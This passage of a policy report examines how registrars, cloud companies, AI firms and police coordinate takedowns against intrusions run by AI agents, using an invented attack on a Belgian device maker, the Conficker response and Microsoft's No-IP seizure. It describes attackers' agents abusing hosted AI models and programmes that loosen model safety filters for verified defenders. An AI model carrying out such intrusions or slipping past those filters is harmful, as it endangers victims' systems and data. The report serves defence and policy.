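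Mandiant and Google's threat intelligence group published guidance on ARTEX and similar programs on 30 October 2026, and CISA now refers defenders to it. Google describes it as remediation advice for "machine-speed intrusions". Mandiant's broader 2026 guide to destructive attacks, which daily.dev summarises, recommends restricting outbound traffic, segmenting networks and using phishing-resistant logins. It also recommends giving staff a way to communicate outside the company's normal systems. Without one, an automated response that disabled the company's logins could leave responders unable to reach each other to reverse it.

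## Coordination among providers, AI companies and police: the documentary record

An organisation can approve containment measures for its own machines in advance, but it has no such authority over the domains, rented servers, AI accounts and other people's routers that an attacker uses. No single body can order all the owners to act, so a victim has to persuade them one at a time.

### An invented attack and who can stop it

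Suppose an attacker's AI agents break into a Belgian maker of medical devices. The agents use a hosted AI model and connect through 300 compromised home routers. Their control server runs at one cloud company, behind a newly registered domain name. They store stolen files at a second cloud company, in an account they hijacked from a dental practice. The device maker discovers the attack at 09:00 on Monday, isolates its machines and sends reports at 10:00.

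| Who has to act | What happens | Done by | Time since the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cloud company | Staff check that the server's customer isn't another victim, copy the disk and suspend the server | Tuesday 10:00 | 24 hours |
| Registrar | An analyst confirms the report and suspends the domain | Wednesday 10:00 | 48 hours |
| Second cloud company | Staff trace the account to the dental practice and wait for it to remove the attacker's access | Wednesday 16:00 | 54 hours |
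| AI company | The device maker doesn't know which model the agents use. The first cloud company finds the attacker's model key on the copied disk on Tuesday at 15:00, and its lawyers take a day to approve passing it on | Wednesday 17:00 | 55 hours |
| Router owners' internet providers | They match addresses and times to customers, then write to them | Half the routers are clean after a month | A month or more |

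The AI company closed the account two hours after hearing about it, but it was the last of the four companies to act. By then, the agents had already had 31 hours to rent a new server and seven hours to register a new domain. If everyone had waited until Wednesday at 17:00 and acted together, the agents would have lost everything except the routers at the same time, but they could have attacked other victims freely until then.

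None of these companies broke a rule. Most rules that apply to them set no deadline for stopping an attack, and the firmest deadlines are for reporting attacks.

### What registrars and registries must do

ICANN has contracts with the registrars that sell domain names under generic endings such as .com, and with the registries that run those endings. Since 5 April 2024, the contracts have required a registrar with "actionable evidence" of abuse to act promptly to stop or disrupt the abuse. Abuse means malware, botnets, phishing, pharming (redirecting people to fake sites) and spam that delivers any of these. According to ICANN's *Advisory* on the contracts, evidence is actionable if it lets the registrar reasonably decide that somebody is using the domain for abuse. A registrar that receives an incomplete report must still check what it can easily look up itself.

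ICANN gives two examples of prompt action. In one, a five-day-old domain shows nothing but a fake bank login, and the registrar suspends it within two business days. In the other, a phishing page sits on a subdomain of a car dealership's three-year-old domain. The registrar can suspend only the whole domain, which would also take down every other franchise's website, so within three business days it asks the owner to remove the page by a set date. A registrar that takes longer than these periods hasn't necessarily broken its contract.

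A registry can meet its duty by passing the evidence to the registrar, or it can act directly. ICANN considers registries better placed to handle threats that span many registrars, such as botnets that generate their own domain names. ICANN's contracts don't cover country-code domains such as .be, which follow national rules.

ICANN enforces the contracts mainly by acting on complaints. In the year to April 2026, it closed about ten phishing cases a month after the registrar had suspended the domain, and about four a month because the registrar lacked actionable evidence (ICANN, 2026). Roughly 46,000 new domains a day end up on blocklists, so complaint-based enforcement can serve only as a spot check. Under its *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026), ICANN would also review companies where abuse is concentrated or slow to disappear, without waiting for a complaint.

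The contracts also don't require a registrar that finds a malicious domain to check whether the same customer has others, so an attacker can lose one domain and keep the rest. In August 2026, the GNSO, the ICANN body that makes policy for generic domain endings, proposed to change this. Its *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026) would require a registrar with actionable evidence against one domain to look for associated ones, using clues such as a shared account, similar names or the same name servers. Hacked domains wouldn't trigger a check. Registrars would have to keep records, but the draft sets no deadline, because most of the working group thought any single deadline would be too long in some cases and too short in others.

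The check would cover only the registrar's own customers. If an agent registered 100 domains, ten at each of ten registrars, one good report could remove ten domains instead of one, but the other 90 would stay active until somebody reported the agent to the other nine registrars. ICANN At-Large's *At-Large Workspace on DNS Abuse Mitigation PDP 1* (2026) gives September 2027 as the date for the final report, so registrars had no duty to run this check in December 2026.

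The GNSO has put off a second proposal, which may matter more for AI agents. It concerns safeguards on unrestricted access to the interfaces that let software register domains in bulk, a feature that Nosyk and colleagues linked to more abuse. Registrars also have 15 days after a sale to verify a new customer's email address or telephone number, but an agent may need the domain for only an hour.

In May 2026, ICANN added a rule that registrars and registries must answer urgent police requests for customers' hidden details within 24 hours, such as those involving a threat to life or critical infrastructure. The rule won't take effect until there is a way to verify that a request comes from the police.

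### The Conficker Working Group

Conficker was a worm that spread through a flaw in Windows from November 2008 and infected millions of computers. Every day, each infected machine generated 250 domain names and tried them all for instructions. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) reports that the company Support Intelligence was registering 500 of these names a day, largely at its own expense, before the worm's author could. In January 2009, the company asked ICANN for help with the fees.

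On 3 February, researchers, Microsoft, the FBI, ICANN and several registries met in Atlanta and agreed on a routine. Researchers would use the malware's code to work out which domain names it would use in the coming days, and the registries would block them. Nobody could compel anyone else to take part, but the Chinese authorities quickly agreed to block names ending in .cn. They may have taken over some that were already registered without checking them first.

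The group announced itself on 12 February. Four days later, Conficker's author released a version that could update without using domain names. The next version, Conficker C, was due to start generating 50,000 names a day on 1 April, across 116 domain suffixes. ICANN had less than three weeks to persuade more than 100 national registries to cooperate, and some of its contact details for them were wrong. Some registries wouldn't block any names without a court order. Piscitello points out that when the list of names changes every day, even one day's delay for a court order can undermine the response.

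The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review for the US Department of Homeland Security based on interviews with 15 members, reports that the working group blocked every domain name on 1 April. In March it had missed two names by mistake, which let the worm's author upgrade more machines. Altogether, nearly a million computers moved to Conficker C.

A single missed domain name did so much damage in March because each machine tried all 250 names on its list. Under Conficker C, each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so one missed name would have let the worm's author reach about 1% of machines that day. Reaching half of them would have taken about 69 missed names. Each miss would therefore have done less damage, but defenders had 200 times as many names to block.

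The author could also reach machines running Conficker C through a peer-to-peer network, which no registry could block. On 8 April, the author began using it to send them the Waledac malware and fake security software. That was the author's last known action. The group had kept the author from regaining the machines that still ran older versions, which made up most of the botnet.

The effort did far less for the owners of the infected computers. At least five million were still infected a year later, and members described the clean-up as an "absolute failure". Nobody identified the malware's author, even though Microsoft offered a $250,000 reward. Some national registries said they would stop blocking domain names because they had to pay for the work themselves.

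The group made few mistakes that hurt outsiders. Some of the generated domain names already had owners, and registries looked into each one before acting. Southwest Airlines owned a name that infected machines were due to contact on 13 March, and it redirected the name to the group's sinkhole before then. The few owners who complained about a wrongful shutdown got their sites back promptly.

The group found it harder to manage its own growth. By late March its main mailing list had at least 300 members, too many to make decisions, and some suspected that the author was reading it. Members later recommended hiring two or three staff to keep track of the work, deciding early who could use the data, and planning the clean-up from the start.

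ICANN afterwards created a process for registries to request contract waivers during security emergencies. Seventeen years after Conficker, *ICANN85 abuse policy discussions expected to move at light speed*, from CENTR, an association of European national registries, calls for a more agile version to deal with generated domains. Webhosting.today's *ICANN Meets June 8* (2026) reports that an ICANN working group is exploring a separate, faster track for them.

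### Microsoft's seizure of No-IP's domains

No-IP gives customers a fixed name for a home computer or camera whose internet address keeps changing. The names are subdomains of domains that No-IP owns, so very many customers share each domain. In June 2014, Microsoft told a federal court in Nevada that criminals were using more than 18,400 of these names to control two families of malware. Microsoft argued that No-IP had consistently failed to prevent the abuse.

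On 26 June, the court let Microsoft take control of 23 of No-IP's domains. Microsoft was supposed to block the malicious names and pass all other traffic on to its destination. According to Krebs on Security (2014), No-IP knew nothing about the case until 07:00 on 30 June, when somebody delivered the court order to its chief executive's home.

Microsoft's servers couldn't handle the billions of queries No-IP normally received each day. No-IP told Krebs on Security that about four million names stopped working, while its *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) gives a figure of nearly five million. One customer had been using the service to watch over an infirm mother by camera. No-IP could find only about 2,000 names on Microsoft's list that were still active, so Microsoft had disconnected roughly 2,000 harmless names for each active malicious one.

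Microsoft said it had fixed the fault on the morning of 1 July, but No-IP disputes this. Microsoft returned 22 domains on 2 July and the last one on 3 July, and each took up to another day to work normally everywhere. In a joint statement, No-IP's *Vitalwerks and Microsoft Reach Settlement*, Microsoft accepted that a technical error had caused the outages and that No-IP's owner, Vitalwerks, had not been knowingly involved with the malware.

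No-IP insists that an email to its abuse team would have been enough. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, supported the company, calling it very responsive to researchers and police. But the joint statement says that Microsoft had found malware that No-IP's own checks had missed, so No-IP needed outside help. Secrecy makes sense when a hosting company is working with criminals, because a warning would let the criminals escape. The court could have given No-IP confidential notice instead, and No-IP's engineers could then have told Microsoft how much traffic to expect.

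### How speed and error trade off

The Conficker group and Microsoft both acted quickly, but a mistake by the Conficker group affected one name, while Microsoft's mistake affected everyone who shared the 23 domains. Registries also checked the researchers' lists for the Conficker group, whereas Microsoft wrote the list, requested the court order and ran the servers.

The speed of reversing a removal matters as much as its accuracy. Four million names offline for three days is 12 million name-days of lost service. If Microsoft had tested its servers for an hour and returned the domains when the servers failed, the loss would have been about 170,000 name-days, or 1.4% as much. A company that can undo a removal within an hour can therefore justify acting on weaker evidence. In the invented attack, the first cloud company could have paused the control server on Monday at little risk, because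 the server had only one customer. The second company had more reason to hesitate, because its customer was a dental practice that needed its files.

### Clouds, routers and European reporting rules

Cloud companies have no equivalent of the ICANN contracts and mostly act under their own terms of service. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to let anyone report illegal content, to handle reports in a timely and careful way, and to give the customer reasons for a removal. It sets no fixed deadline for acting on a report, and a control server is less clearly illegal content than a phishing page is.

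Cloud companies generally require a working payment method, which is a weak identity check. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to verify their foreign customers' identities, but two years later it hadn't issued a final rule. Such a rule would make it harder for an attacker to replace a closed account with a new one, but it wouldn't have kept the attacker out of the dental practice's account, because the account's owner would have passed any identity check.

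Home routers take longest to clean because their owners rarely know that anything is wrong. Only the internet provider can match an address to a household, and notifying the customer doesn't repair the router. Police can sometimes clean routers remotely with a court's permission. The FBI did this in the winter of 2023–24, removing malware used by Chinese state hackers from hundreds of American routers. But a US warrant doesn't cover routers in Belgium, and restarting a router without fixing its weakness could let the attackers back in.

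EU law is stricter about reporting. Under the NIS2 Directive, organisations in important sectors, including medical-device makers and cloud providers, must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report within a month of that notification. The invented firm's early warning would be due at 09:00 on Tuesday, an hour before anybody removed anything. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has also required manufacturers to report a flaw in their products within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. This requirement would apply to the maker of the routers.

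These reports go to national authorities and emergency response teams, which can warn their counterparts abroad. The reports don't oblige a registrar or cloud company to act. A national team could still save the victim time by contacting all five kinds of recipient at once, since it is more likely than a device maker to know whom to call.

### What AI companies share

AI companies publish reports about accounts they have banned. These help defenders recognise an attacker's methods, but they come too late to help with a takedown. Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 campaign in September 2025 and disclosed it two months later. Just Security notes that some experts also wanted more details that others could act on, such as sample prompts.

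Companies can exchange information faster in private. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Their exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether other companies are warned about a banned attacker before the attacker starts using their models. The Forum also doesn't include every company whose models attackers use. For example, one of the attackers who used ARTEX relied mainly on DeepSeek, which isn't a member.

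An agreement among AI companies also does not connect them to everyone else who holds evidence. In the hypothetical attack, a cloud company had the key that identified the account. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations only when they compared stolen credentials.

The AI company in the example might want to share the attacker's payment details, internet addresses and prompts. Privacy law limits this, because the account may belong to an innocent person whose key somebody stole. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation recognises network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data, but only as far as necessary. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act restricts when some providers may voluntarily give the contents of customers' communications to the government, with exceptions that include emergencies. A company that wrongly names a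 customer as a criminal may also be sued.

### The US law on sharing threat information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of these risks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, it authorises companies to share information about threats with the government and each other. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* adds that the act protects companies that follow its conditions from some lawsuits, and protects what they share from public disclosure and some regulatory uses. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat.

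Competition law is a particular worry for AI companies because they are rivals. The act lets rivals exchange technical signs of an attack, but it doesn't permit them to organize boycotts or exchange customer lists. A shared list of banned customers could resemble both. Sharing evidence and letting each company decide whom to ban is probably safer, though slower.

The act has also become unreliable. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it on 12 November, at first only until the end of January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025). A later extension ran to 30 September 2026. The House then approved another, until 11 December, according to Alger's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (2026). Under that extension, the act was still in force in early December 2026.

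Short renewals can do lasting damage to information sharing, because lawyers have to decide whether to build a sharing system around a law that may soon expire. After the law was revived in November 2025, Cybersecurity Dive noted that companies that had stopped sharing might not start again with another deadline so close. Even a permanent renewal would only make it easier to share evidence, because the act doesn't require anyone to share information or remove anything.

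### Access to AI models for verified defenders

Defenders need AI companies' help with forensic work as well as takedowns. Under an access programme, an AI company checks the identity of a person or company in advance and then loosens the safety filters for them. This spares defenders the refusals that Hugging Face met in July. OpenAI started one such programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026.

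Such programmes help only defenders who join before an attack. The invented device maker probably wouldn't have joined, but it could hire a response company that had. Defenders' accounts also become a target, because a criminal who stole one would get a capable model with fewer restrictions. Providers can reduce this risk by limiting access to named staff, requiring a physical security key to log in, and watching for use that doesn't fit an investigation. A victim may also not want an AI company to see its stolen credentials, which is another reason to keep an open-weight model in reserve.

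### Proposals for faster joint action

Each of these proposals would shorten a different delay in the invented attack.

| Proposal | Time it could save | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed standards of evidence | The registrar and cloud companies don't have to ask for missing details | Staff trust a report because it looks complete |
| Requests that software can read | Checking begins when the report arrives, even at night | Attackers send false reports in bulk |
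| Agreements on data sharing, signed in advance | The first cloud company passes on the model key a day earlier | Customers' data travels further than it needs to |
| Standing court orders | The victim doesn't need a new hearing for each new domain | A mistake in the original order spreads to new targets |

Advance agreement on data sharing looks the most valuable here. If the first cloud company's lawyers had approved the exchange beforehand, the AI company could have closed the account at 17:00 on Tuesday. The agents would have had seven hours to replace the server instead of 31, and they would have lost access to the model before they lost the domain. Advance agreement would also carry less risk than faster removal, because the AI company would still make its own decision.

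Registrars and registries already publish guidelines on what a good abuse report contains, such as a screenshot and the full web address. Putting these details in a machine-readable format would save abuse desks time, but only if somebody controls who can submit reports. AI agents can easily write convincing false reports, which a criminal could use to shut down a rival or a legitimate business. Recipients could give priority to reporters with a good record, as long as they still considered reports from newcomers.

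Courts already grant orders against unidentified defendants. In *Google LLC v. Does 1–25* (2025), for example, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York issued an injunction against the operators of BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million devices. A standing order goes further by letting a company add new domains as the attacker registers them. Microsoft obtained one against a Russian state hacking group in 2017, with a court-appointed official to review its requests. Such an order is particularly useful when a registry won't act without a court order. But it binds only companies within the court's jurisdiction, and the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network notes that whether a registry requires a court order depends partly on the law in its home country.

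Critics object that faster removal leaves less room for due process. CircleID's *Looking Ahead* argues that the line between domain abuse and other online problems is thin, so a duty to act swiftly can lead registrars to block legitimate speech. Customers may not know which company made the decision. The Business Constituency (2026), which represents commercial internet users at ICANN, wants mandatory action on associated domains within a set time, but also a way for the owners to challenge it. In GNSO's *DNS Abuse PDP1* (2026), the transcript of a May working group meeting, members discuss the harm mistakes would do to innocent owners. The committee that represents governments considered remedies outside the group's scope.

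Separating a short freeze from permanent removal could meet part of this objection. A provider could freeze a new domain or server for 24 hours on evidence that meets an agreed standard, and tell the customer immediately. The freeze would end automatically unless a person confirmed it. For hacked sites and shared domains such as No-IP's, a person would have to approve the freeze before it began. An attacker would still lose the server within minutes, and a wrongly accused customer would be offline for at most a day. Even a day offline could be expensive for a small online shop, so the provider should also have to answer appeals within hours and perhaps compensate customers for mistakes.

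Procedure does less to address the worry about concentrated power. After the No-IP seizure, SANS Internet Storm Center warned that the same reasoning could justify filtering Amazon's or Microsoft's own cloud services, which criminals also use. A large company is unlikely to face that treatment because it can afford to fight in court, whereas No-IP learned of its case only after losing its domains. In Dark Reading's *Botnet Takedowns Spur Debate Over Effectiveness, Ethics* (2013), the security researcher David Dittrich urges companies to try cooperation and reporting before they attempt a takedown. Microsoft's Richard Boscovich wants more companies to lead takedowns, which would spread the power but also create more chances for error.

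The Conficker group divided the power differently, among researchers, registries and Georgia Tech, a university that held the data as a neutral party. Negotiating this took weeks in 2009, but the resulting routine handled tens of thousands of domain names a day. This suggests that checks by independent parties need not slow each removal if the parties have agreed on them beforehand.
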